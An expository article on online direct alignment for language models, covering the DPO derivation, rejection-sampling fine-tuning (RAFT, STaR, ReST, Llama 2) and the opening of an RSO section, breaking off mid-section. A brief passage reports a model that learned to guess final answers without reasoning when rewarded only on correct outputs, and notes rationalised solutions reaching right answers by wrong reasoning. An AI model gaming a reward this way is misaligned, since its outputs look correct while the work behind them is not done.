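# Online direct alignment methods: rejection-sampling fine-tuning, RSO, iterative DPO and self-rewarding models

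## Preference training and the meaning of on-policy data

Online direct alignment methods train language models on answers the models have just produced. The model generates several answers to a prompt, the answers are scored or compared, a simple loss function is used to update the model, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. Developers use these methods in post-training, the stage after pretraining that turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. "Direct" means that the loss acts on the probabilities of whole answers, without reinforcement learning. "Online" means that the answers are generated during training rather than taken from a dataset collected beforehand.

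The four main types of online direct alignment methods are rejection-sampling fine-tuning, RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimization), online and iterative DPO (direct preference optimization), and self-rewarding models. All four rest on the claim that a model learns more from judgements of its own current answers than from judgements of answers from another source.

### Policies, labellers and pairs

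*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates preference training with a tourist's question about which places to visit in Paris. Suppose a model produces two answers. One recommends Notre-Dame and describes the cathedral, and the other advises the tourist to avoid Paris and plan a trip to the countryside.

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities:

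$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters. Viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, the model is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to imitate given answers by minimising $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which raises the probability of each token in those answers. SFT can use the Notre-Dame answer if someone confirms that it is good, but it must leave out the countryside answer. A preference pair uses both, recording the prompt, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. Such comparisons are also often easier to collect than well-written demonstrations. The labeller, which makes the comparison, may be a person, a trained scoring model,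 a second language model prompted to act as judge, an automatic check such as a matching final answer, or the policy itself.

To get from comparisons to something a computer can optimise, most of the field relies on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. The model supposes that every answer has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$ and that the labeller prefers the first of two answers with probability

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

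If the Notre-Dame answer has reward 2 and the countryside answer has reward 0, the labeller picks Notre-Dame about 88 per cent of the time. If the rewards are equal, the labeller picks each answer half the time. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to both rewards changes nothing, which matters below. The assumption is strong because it rules out a labeller who prefers a first answer to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Giving each answer a single score cannot produce that cycle.

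A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers usually start from the SFT model, add a layer that outputs one number, and minimise $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over preference pairs.

### The objective and its solution

With a reward in hand, the obvious next step is to make high-reward answers more probable. Doing this without restraint goes badly. A reward model is accurate only in the neighbourhood of the answers that trained it, and a policy that maximises the score alone can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

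$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, part of a course on post-training, sets out the short proof line by line. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

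The ideal policy reweights each answer's probability under the reference policy by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. For example, if the Paris question has only two possible answers, the reference policy might give Notre-Dame 20 per cent and the countryside 80. With rewards of 2 and 0, the ideal policy gives Notre-Dame about 65 per cent when $\beta=1$ and 93 per cent when $\beta=0.5$. When $\beta=4$, Notre-Dame gets only 29 per cent, so the worse answer remains more likely even under the ideal policy.

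$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers to a prompt, and a real prompt has far too many for anyone to compute it. This means we can't calculate $\pi^*$ and sample from it directly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the direct methods were designed to simplify, instead approaches $\pi^*$ by trial and error. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy. RLHF usually requires four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a model that predicts future reward.

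### DPO in a few lines

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can read the solution backwards. Take logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley–Terry model. The chosen and the rejected answer belong to the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ occurs in both rewards and cancels from their difference. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. Put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, ask for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most likely, and the result is the DPO loss:

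$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The difference of logarithms in the second formula is the answer's log-ratio, which is positive if the policy makes the answer more likely than the reference does. In the toy case, with $\beta=1$, the Notre-Dame answer went from 20 to 65 per cent, a log-ratio of about 1.18, and the countryside answer went from 80 to 35 per cent, a log-ratio of about −0.82. The difference between the two log-ratios is 2, which equals the gap between the two rewards, as expected from the algebra.

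The quantity $\hat r$, called the implicit reward, measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability relative to the reference policy. Including the reference probabilities keeps preferences the policy already had from counting towards the reward. The factor $\beta$ plays the role of the KL penalty, since with a large $\beta$ a small movement away from the reference is enough to account for a strong preference. Each gradient update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with both changes multiplied by a weight, $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$. This weight is 0.5 when training begins, 0.12 when the chosen answer's implicit reward is higher by 2, and 0.88 when it is lower by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

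However, the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can improve even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the Paris question again has its full range of answers, training could lower the probability of the Notre-Dame answer from 20 per cent to 10 and that of the countryside answer from 80 per cent to 10. The loss would improve because the rejected answer fell further, but four fifths of the probability would now be on answers that appear in no preference pair. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this displacement as one potential reason why online methods can do better than plain DPO, but adds that its practical impact is not well known. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, make the related theoretical point that a lower DPO loss does not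 guarantee a higher expected reward.

Two other pairwise losses turn up repeatedly in the literature. Write $\Delta$ for the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, without the factor $\beta$. DPO then minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and the alternatives are:

- IPO (identity preference optimization): $\big(\Delta-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$
- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration): $\max(0,\;1-\beta\Delta)$

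The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large the margin already is. IPO aims at a fixed margin and penalises overshooting it, which curbs overfitting to labels that may be noisy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains a drawback of the fixed margin: if the reference policy favours the rejected answer strongly enough, a policy can reach zero loss and still rank the pair wrongly. This happens in the two-answer Paris case with $\beta=1$, where a perfect IPO fit would leave Notre-Dame, the preferred answer, at about 29 per cent.

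SLiC stops increasing $\Delta$ once it reaches $1/\beta$. The formula above is the variant that Guo and colleagues used. They set $\beta$ to 0.002, so the stopping point was a log-ratio difference of 500, which was presumably almost never reached. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the original version in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) instead combines a margin-based ranking term with an ordinary SFT term, which keeps the policy near its starting point.

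### Who wrote the answers, and when the labels came

The DPO loss has the same form whether the policy in training has just written the two answers or a different model wrote them last year. This made DPO attractive, since anyone could download a public preference dataset and start training. The source of the answers still matters when the dataset is finite, because the pairs carry information only about the kinds of answers they contain. It would not matter with unlimited data of every kind.

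People often confuse the distinction between on-policy and off-policy data with the one between online and offline training. Data is on-policy if the answers come from the current policy or a very recent copy of it, and off-policy if they come from people, other models or a much older copy. Training is offline if it uses a dataset fixed in advance, and online if it collects new answers and labels as it proceeds.

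Online training and on-policy data usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Training on last year's public dataset is offline and off-policy. Training is online and on-policy if the current model answers a prompt twice and a judge compares the answers before the next update. If a stronger model writes the answers while the judge labels them live, training is online but off-policy. A policy can also answer every prompt once, labellers can compare the results, and training can then run for days on the fixed dataset. That is offline training on data that was on-policy when training began. The original outline of DPO follows this procedure, sampling pairs from the reference policy and having people label them before optimising.

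Papers use "online" and "on-policy" in different ways. Guo and colleagues define online learning as requiring both fresh labels and on-policy answers, and they no longer count answers as on-policy once the policy has been updated even once since they were sampled. Lambert reports a looser usage by the makers of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from November 2024, who wanted their preference data to be on-policy "in a sense", with some answers from the model they were tuning mixed into a larger pool from other models. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, classify the whole field solely by who produced the answers, and place online preference optimisation in between, as preference supervision that has moved closer to the learner's own answers. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*,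 note that methods which gather data in batches are, strictly speaking, only partially online.

Freshness is probably best treated as a matter of degree. Lanchantin and colleagues measure it by $s$, the number of parameter updates between refreshes of the policy copy that generates answers. At $s=1$, the newest version of the policy generates every answer. At $s=\infty$, the copy never changes after the start, which is offline training. They also tested values of 5, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online.

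### Two ways a fixed dataset drifts out of date

Guo and colleagues distinguish two gaps between a fixed dataset and the policy trained on it. The first, the initial shift, exists before training begins, because another model wrote the answers and the policy would have written different ones. To show such a gap, they used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, as the policy and found that it assigned clearly lower probability to summaries by Google's PaLM 2-S than to its own. We would expect this of any two dissimilar models, so the measurement establishes that the gap exists but not whether it does harm.

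Training itself causes the gradual shift. Even if the policy wrote every answer in the dataset, each update changes the policy while the dataset stays the same. Suppose that training on the original Paris pair succeeds and the policy now recommends Notre-Dame nearly every time. It may now have new faults, such as giving outdated opening hours or adding three paragraphs of architectural history. The dataset has no comparison between a good Notre-Dame answer and a bad one, because the answers collected for it differed in whether they mentioned the countryside.

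To reduce the initial shift, Rafailov and colleagues recommend that a team without access to the model that generated a dataset's answers first run SFT on the chosen answers and use the result as the reference policy. This brings the starting point closer to the data, but addressing the gradual shift requires collecting new answers.

Labelling the new answers with a reward model solves only part of the distribution shift problem. The policy gets feedback on what it currently writes, but a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons has to score answers increasingly unlike its own training data.

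### The common loop

With these terms fixed, one procedure describes all four branches of the family.

1. Take a batch of prompts, the Paris question among them.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the policy or a recent copy.
3. Have the labeller score or compare the answers.
4. Select what to train on: the best answer alone, or a chosen and a rejected one.
5. Update the policy with an SFT loss or a pairwise loss.
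6. Repeat, sampling from the updated policy.

One pass through these steps is a round. The selection step involves several decisions. Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one when a reward model scores the answers. In mathematics, where a program can check the final result, they pair a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. If the answers to a prompt are all correct or all incorrect, no such pair exists, and they skip the prompt for that step.

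The loop also involves three policies that are easy to confuse because they start out identical: the policy being trained, the copy that writes the answers, and the reference policy in the loss. Kim and colleagues analyse an algorithm that updates the answer-writing copy every round but keeps the original model as the reference. Lanchantin and colleagues keep the reference fixed in some runs and update it along with the answer-writing copy in others. Updating the reference weakens the penalty for long-run drift, because the loss in each round penalizes distance only from that round's starting point.

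The branches differ mainly in three respects.

| Method | Labeller | Loss | How often new answers are sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Reward model or verifiable reward | SFT on the answers kept | Once, or again each round |
| RSO | Reward model | Pairwise (DPO or SLiC type) | Once in the basic form, from the SFT policy |
| Online and iterative DPO | Reward model, judge or verifiable reward | DPO, sometimes IPO or SLiC | From every update to every round |
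| Self-rewarding models | The policy itself, prompted as a judge | DPO | Every round |

Guo and colleagues classify RSO as both on-policy and online. That seems generous, because its basic form samples all its answers before the main training starts. By their strict definition, the data stops being on-policy after the first update.

The losses in the table are closely related. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the gradient of every post-training method in one form, with a source of answers and a coefficient that sets how strongly to raise or lower the log-probability of each token. In SFT the coefficient is always 1. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a correctness check, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. DPO gives the chosen answer a positive coefficient and the rejected answer a negative one of equal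 size. The online version of a method can keep the same coefficient rule and change only the source of the answers.

Sampling from the policy during training complicates the gradient, because the parameters $\theta$ affect the loss both directly and through the answers sampled. Guo and colleagues ignore the second effect. They block the gradient at the sampling and labelling steps and differentiate the loss as though the pair had come from a fixed dataset.

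Policy-gradient methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) estimate the gradient of expected reward, weighting each token by how far the outcome exceeded a baseline. PPO takes this baseline from a learned value model, while GRPO uses the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. The direct methods instead treat each fresh batch as an ordinary dataset and minimise an SFT or pairwise loss on it. They therefore need no value model and can, in principle, reuse answers from an older policy or another model.

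## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning: keeping the best samples and imitating them

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest of these methods because it needs no loss beyond the SFT loss. The policy samples $n$ answers to each prompt and is trained to imitate only the highest-scoring ones. If four answers about Paris score 2, 0.5, 0 and −1, only the first enters the training set. The next round samples from the updated policy, whose typical answer should resemble the previous policy's best of four.

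Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the top answer, or every correct one, so its name is a little misleading. In statistics, rejection sampling means accepting each draw with a calculated probability so that the accepted draws follow a chosen distribution, which is what RSO does.

### RAFT, the basic loop

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, is the simplest form of the method. Each round takes a batch of prompts (2,048 in the paper's language-model experiments), draws $K$ answers to each, keeps the one with the highest reward, and runs SFT on the current policy for two passes over the kept answers. The rounds continue until the average reward stops rising. Only the order of the answers to the same prompt matters, so doubling every reward doesn't change which ones are kept. To apply an optional KL penalty, the algorithm subtracts $\beta$ times each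 answer's log-ratio from its reward before ranking the answers.

Dong and colleagues tested RAFT on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model, using a public dataset of answers compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. After SFT on the dataset's chosen answers, the model's answers to test prompts averaged a reward of 0.77. PPO raised this to 2.08 and RAFT with $K=32$ to 2.29. On 100 test prompts, human judges preferred the RAFT model's answer 66 times and the PPO model's 14 times, with 20 ties. Against a second PPO model, trained with a weaker KL penalty, they preferred RAFT's answer 44 times and PPO's 32 times. The comparison also favours RAFT because it updated the whole model, whereas Dong and colleagues had too little memory to do the same with PPO and used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights.

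Drawing more answers helps, but with quickly diminishing returns. At a fixed sampling temperature (a setting that makes answers more varied as it rises), going from 8 draws to 32 raised RAFT's final reward from 2.18 to 2.33. Dong and colleagues explain the diminishing returns with a bound. If rewards are bounded by $B$, taking the best of $K$ answers adds at most $B\sqrt{\tfrac12\log K}$ to the average, so going from 8 draws to 32 raises this maximum gain by only 29 per cent. They give this slow growth as their reason for iterating.

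### What best-of-n does to a distribution

Some short mathematics shows how far selection can move a policy. Take one prompt, and for each possible answer let $u$ be the share of the policy's answers that score lower. An answer with $u=0.9$ beats 90 per cent of what the policy writes. If no two answers tie, a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws lies below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence of the best-of-$n$ distribution from the original policy follows directly:

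$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

A fresh draw from the original policy beats the selected answer with probability $1/(n+1)$, because each of the $n+1$ independent draws is equally likely to be the best. The selected answer therefore wins with probability $n/(n+1)$. For $n=4$, the KL divergence is 0.64 nats (units based on natural logarithms) and the win rate is 80 per cent. For $n=64$, they are 3.17 nats and 98.5 per cent. Ties, including the same answer drawn twice, can only make the divergence smaller.

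Since the factor $u^{n-1}$ in the density equals $\exp((n-1)\log u)$, the best-of-$n$ distribution is exactly the ideal policy for the KL-penalised objective when the reward is $\log u$ and $\beta=1/(n-1)$. This reward depends only on rank, so it doesn't matter how much higher the best Paris answer scores than the next.

If SFT fits perfectly, the policy after one round is the best-of-$n$ distribution. A draw from it lies below $u$ with probability $u^n$. The best of $n$ such draws lies below $u$ with probability $(u^n)^n=u^{n^2}$, and after $t$ rounds the probability is $u^{n^t}$. Thus $t$ perfectly fitted rounds are equivalent to best-of-$n^t$ from the original policy. Three rounds with $n=4$ give best-of-64, with a KL divergence of about 3.17 nats from the original policy, using 12 draws per prompt instead of 64.

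Real training falls well short of perfectly imitating the best samples, as the RAFT experiments show. At temperature 1, the best of 8 answers from the starting model had an average reward of 2.48, so one perfect round would have raised the policy's average to about that level. The runs with $K=8$ took 15 to 18 rounds to converge, and the trained model averaged 2.14. For $K=32$, the starting model's best answers averaged 3.43, and the trained model reached 2.29.

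Part of the shortfall arises because even 18 batches of 2,048 prompts cover fewer than half of the 82,147 training prompts, so for most prompts the model must generalise from winning answers to other prompts. One winner per prompt is also a very small sample of the best-of-$n$ distribution, and SFT copies the winner's accidental phrasing along with whatever made it win. A flawed reward model adds to the problem because picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers it overrates, and the next round builds on those errors.

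### Correct answers and hard prompts

With a verifiable reward, many answers tie, since each is either correct or incorrect. The formula for the KL divergence no longer holds, and the number that matters is the chance of getting anything to imitate. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct answer in $n$ draws is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the policy solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of $n=8$ samples is correct is about 34 per cent, so roughly two thirds of such problems contribute nothing to the round. With 32 samples, the chance rises to 81 per cent. If the policy solves a problem only 1 per cent of the time, the chance with 32 samples is 28 per cent.

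The training set is also weighted towards problems that the policy can already solve. With 8 draws per problem, a 90 per cent success rate yields 7.2 correct answers on average, 18 times the 0.4 from a 5 per cent success rate.

With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, the policy after one round would be the old policy restricted to its correct answers. It would solve every problem for which $p$ had been above zero, so a second round would not improve it. The gains seen in experiments from later rounds must therefore come from an imperfect first fit and from problems that the policy first answers correctly only after it has improved.

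STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, also gets training data from problems the model fails to solve. The model writes one solution per problem, always choosing the most probable next token, and STaR keeps the solution if its final answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, STaR puts the correct answer into the prompt and asks for a solution that leads to it, a step called rationalisation. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, tried rationalisation in preliminary experiments and got many more solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning, which a check on the final answer cannot catch.

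Singh and colleagues sampled more instead. Their method, ReST-EM, drew 32 solutions for each of 7,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset and 64 for each of 2,342 programming problems in APPS, then kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. In the example above, with 32 draws, this cap reduces the easy problem's advantage from 18:1 to about 6:1.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The first builds a target distribution by multiplying the policy's probability for each answer by that answer's reward. The second fits the policy to that target by maximum likelihood, which here means SFT. If both steps are carried out exactly, they never lower a lower bound on the log-probability of success. When the reward is 0 or 1, the target is the old policy restricted to correct answers.

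ReST-EM raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 models by about 6 points on MATH and by 5.6 to 6.4 points on APPS. Repeated rounds helped more on MATH than on APPS. On MATH, the larger model reached 41.0 per cent after two rounds and 41.9 after three, while a single round with three times as many samples gave 40.3. So for the same total number of samples, new answers from an improved policy worked slightly better than more answers from the original one. The difference is small, though, and Singh and colleagues attributed a small unexpected drop in another experiment to chance variation in fine-tuning. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second lowered test accuracy while training accuracy kept rising. They suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH.

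### Which checkpoint, and whose answers

RAFT fine-tunes the current policy in each round, while STaR and ReST-EM retrain the original model on the newest answers, so errors in the weights do not accumulate. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on programming. Accuracy on APPS was similar, but models that restarted from the base model did much better on HumanEval, a benchmark outside the training data.

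ReST, the method that ReST-EM simplifies, continues from the latest policy and trains on each batch of samples several times. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) splits training into Grow and Improve steps. A Grow step samples many answers from the current policy and adds them to the original human data. Several Improve steps then train on that pool, each with a higher reward threshold, for example 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher thresholds leave less data, so each Improve step uses a lower learning rate than the last to limit overfitting. Because the same threshold applies to all prompts, a hard prompt may drop out altogether, while RAFT would keep its highest-scoring answer even if the score were low.

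Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation. For German to English, the model trained only on human translations had an average reward of 70.9 out of 100. One Grow step and four Improve steps raised it to 77.8, and a second Grow step followed by three Improve steps raised it to 83.1. Reusing old samples with stricter filters therefore gained about as much as collecting and filtering a new pool. On an internal English-to-Chinese dataset, the second Grow step added only 0.8 points. PPO, with about as much data as one Grow step provides, reached 71.6 on the German task. All these scores come from the reward model that did the filtering, so higher scores need not mean better translations. Human raters did prefer ReST's translations to the supervised baseline's.

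The policy doesn't have to write the answers itself, and in several experiments from 2023 it did better when another model wrote them. Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model, on the best samples that LLaMA-7B produced during a RAFT run. It reached an average reward of 0.74, against 0.21 when it learned from its own best samples. Singh and colleagues found that the smaller PaLM 2 model gained more from the larger model's correct solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems.

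Singh and colleagues got better results from fine-tuning on model-written solutions than on the human-written ones supplied with MATH, using one solution per question for the same 5,000 or so questions. They suggest this is because the model's own solutions are closer to what it would write anyway. But the smaller PaLM 2 model also learned more from the larger model's solutions than from human ones, so an answer need not be strictly on-policy to have this advantage. When the loss only imitates, a source's ability to solve more problems can matter more than an exact match to the policy.

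### Llama 2

The best-documented large application from this period is Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. For each prompt, the most recent model generated $K$ answers, and the best reward model available at the time selected one as the new target for SFT. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated these samples. The smaller models were trained on its selected answers, so their data was off-policy from the start.

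The team kept retraining its reward models so that they stayed accurate on the policy's latest answers. Every week, human annotators compared answers from the latest chat models, adding to a training set that passed 1.4 million comparisons. The team also had to adjust the sampling temperature. RLHF had made the model's answers less varied at ordinary settings, so the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 answers was 1.2 to 1.3.

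Up to V3, each version learned only from the answers of the version just before it. The models kept improving overall, but this made V3 worse than its predecessors at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines in poems. From then on, the team added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the pool. Touvron and colleagues report that this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they publish no figures. The episode is mixed evidence for the claim that fresh data matters, because the reward model needed recent comparisons but the policy did better with a mixture of new and old answers.

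Versions up to V4 used rejection sampling alone. After that, the team ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampling checkpoint before sampling again. Touvron and colleagues say the two methods differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling explores many answers to a prompt from one fixed policy, whereas PPO draws a single answer and updates the policy before drawing the next. They add that repeated rounds of rejection sampling narrow this difference.

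The versions compare as follows.

| Method | Answers kept | Model that SFT starts from | Older samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One solution if correct, plus rationalisations | Original pretrained model | Dropped each round |
| RAFT | Highest-scoring answer per prompt | Current policy | Dropped each round |
| ReST | Every answer above a rising threshold | Latest policy | Reused across Improve steps, with the human data |
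| ReST-EM | Up to ten correct answers per problem | Original pretrained model | Dropped each round |
| Llama 2-Chat | Highest-scoring answer per prompt, from the 70B model | Base model | Dropped up to V3, then the best from all rounds |

### No push away from bad answers

All five versions discard the failed samples. Raising the probability of good answers does take some probability from bad ones, because the probabilities must sum to one. But it takes probability from every answer outside the training set, including correct answers that the policy did not happen to sample. A wrong solution can even become more likely if it shares its first nine lines with a correct one, because SFT raises the probability of those lines.

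*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) describes two limitations of training only on good answers. The positive-only loss reaches its minimum when the policy matches the sampling distribution restricted to good answers, so the policy can learn nothing more without new samples. The compute used to generate wrong answers also contributes nothing to training, and on hard problems that is most of the compute.

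Discarding failures keeps training stable. If training instead lowered the log-probability of every wrong answer in a fixed dataset, the loss could improve forever by pushing the probability of a few wrong answers towards zero, because log-probability has no lower bound. This would also damage the rest of the model. A fixed dataset makes the problem worse because it keeps supplying the same wrong answers, however unlikely they become. On-policy sampling limits it because the model seldom generates an answer that has become rare.

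TOPR, proposed by Le Roux and colleagues, treats correct answers exactly as SFT does. It also trains the model to make wrong answers less likely, but weights each one by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, capped at 1. A wrong answer therefore has less effect on training as the policy stops producing it. In experiments with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, training on correct answers alone was stable but reached clearly lower accuracy than training on all the answers with TOPR. The difference was largest on questions the model had rarely or never solved.

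They then varied the weight given to correct answers. On both GSM8K and MATH, accuracy peaked when correct answers carried about 10 to 20 per cent of the total weight, and dropped markedly above 50 per cent. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning gives them all of the weight. A low share of correct answers also helped over repeated rounds of training. On GSM8K, keeping one correct solution per problem and filling the rest of the batch with wrong ones led to 79.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for a randomly selected batch. This method helped less in the early rounds on MATH, when correct solutions were still scarce.

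### RAFT against reinforcement learning

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that RAFT did not lose badly to methods that use negative examples, which is surprising if those examples are very valuable. They trained two models on about 860,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers, drawing four solutions to each of 1,024 problems per round. The table gives average percentage accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks. Reinforce, the simplest policy-gradient method, here gives each correct answer a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1.

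| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not tested |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Plain RAFT came within a fraction of a point of PPO on the Qwen model and beat iterative DPO by 3.5 points. RAFT++ still trains only on correct answers, but it adjusts for reusing the same batch over several updates. It weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, and caps this ratio. RAFT++ almost matched GRPO, but without the cap, the weighting did worse than plain RAFT.

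Xiong and colleagues ran iterative DPO with separate code, which may partly explain its low score. Xiong and Dong led both this comparison and the earlier work on RAFT, which could have biased the comparison in RAFT's favor, though they tuned every method.

GRPO still finished ahead. RAFT++ improved faster at first, but it slowed noticeably after about 100 rounds and then fell behind. Over the same period its entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, dropped much faster than GRPO's, which may explain the slowdown. A policy with low entropy writes nearly the same solution every time, so drawing four solutions gives it little to choose from. Xiong and colleagues tested this explanation by loosening the upper limit on the probability ratio, which lets unlikely tokens in correct answers gain more probability. Entropy then fell less, and RAFT++ improved more in the later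 rounds.

Xiong and colleagues also tested which parts of GRPO improve on plain Reinforce. The largest improvement came from skipping problems for which all four sampled solutions were wrong. For a problem with a 5 per cent success rate, that happens 81 per cent of the time. Such a group contains only examples to avoid, and they suspect that its large, misleading updates can dominate training. GRPO skips these groups automatically, because it subtracts the group's average score from each score, which leaves zero when all four are equal. Skipping all-correct groups made little difference on its own, and so did dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO's other refinement. RAFT keeps only correct answers, so it also skips all-wrong groups. This partly explains why it competes so well with methods that use negative examples, and even beats plain Reinforce on the LLaMA model.

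How much is lost by learning from correct answers alone seems to depend on the model. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained three models on correct answers only, on wrong answers only, and on both, using a variant of GRPO called DAPO for the last. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Xiong and colleagues had used, either kind of answer alone helped, and using both helped more. On a Qwen model that had already been trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, either kind alone made performance worse. Qwen3-8B-Base failed with either kind alone. With correct answers only, its reward dropped sharply and then recovered, because the model had learned to guess the final answer without working it out. With wrong answers only, it made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text.

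Training on correct answers alone also shortened solutions and lowered entropy, while training on wrong answers alone lengthened solutions and kept entropy up. To find out why, Tang and colleagues counted short word sequences in the models' solutions. Models trained on correct answers increasingly repeated sequences from earlier correct solutions, while those trained on wrong answers produced more sequences that had never appeared before. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training worked best when correct answers had half the weight of wrong ones. Le Roux and colleagues found an optimum that favoured wrong answers even more, but their data was more off-policy and they used a different loss, so the exact ratio probably does not transfer between set-ups.

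*ReST-RL* (2025) keeps the reward filter but replaces imitation with GRPO. The filter selects promising partial solutions, the policy writes new endings for them, and GRPO trains on both the good and bad endings. This method outperformed ordinary GRPO, DAPO and a combination of ReST with DPO on several programming benchmarks.

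## RSO: drawing training pairs from an estimate of the optimal policy

RSO (statistical rejection sampling optimization) also samples many answers and filters them with a reward model, but its filter is random, and the surviving answers become preference pairs instead of targets for imitation. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, designed the filter so that these answers resemble draws from $\pi^*$, the optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective.

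### Why the source of the pairs might matter

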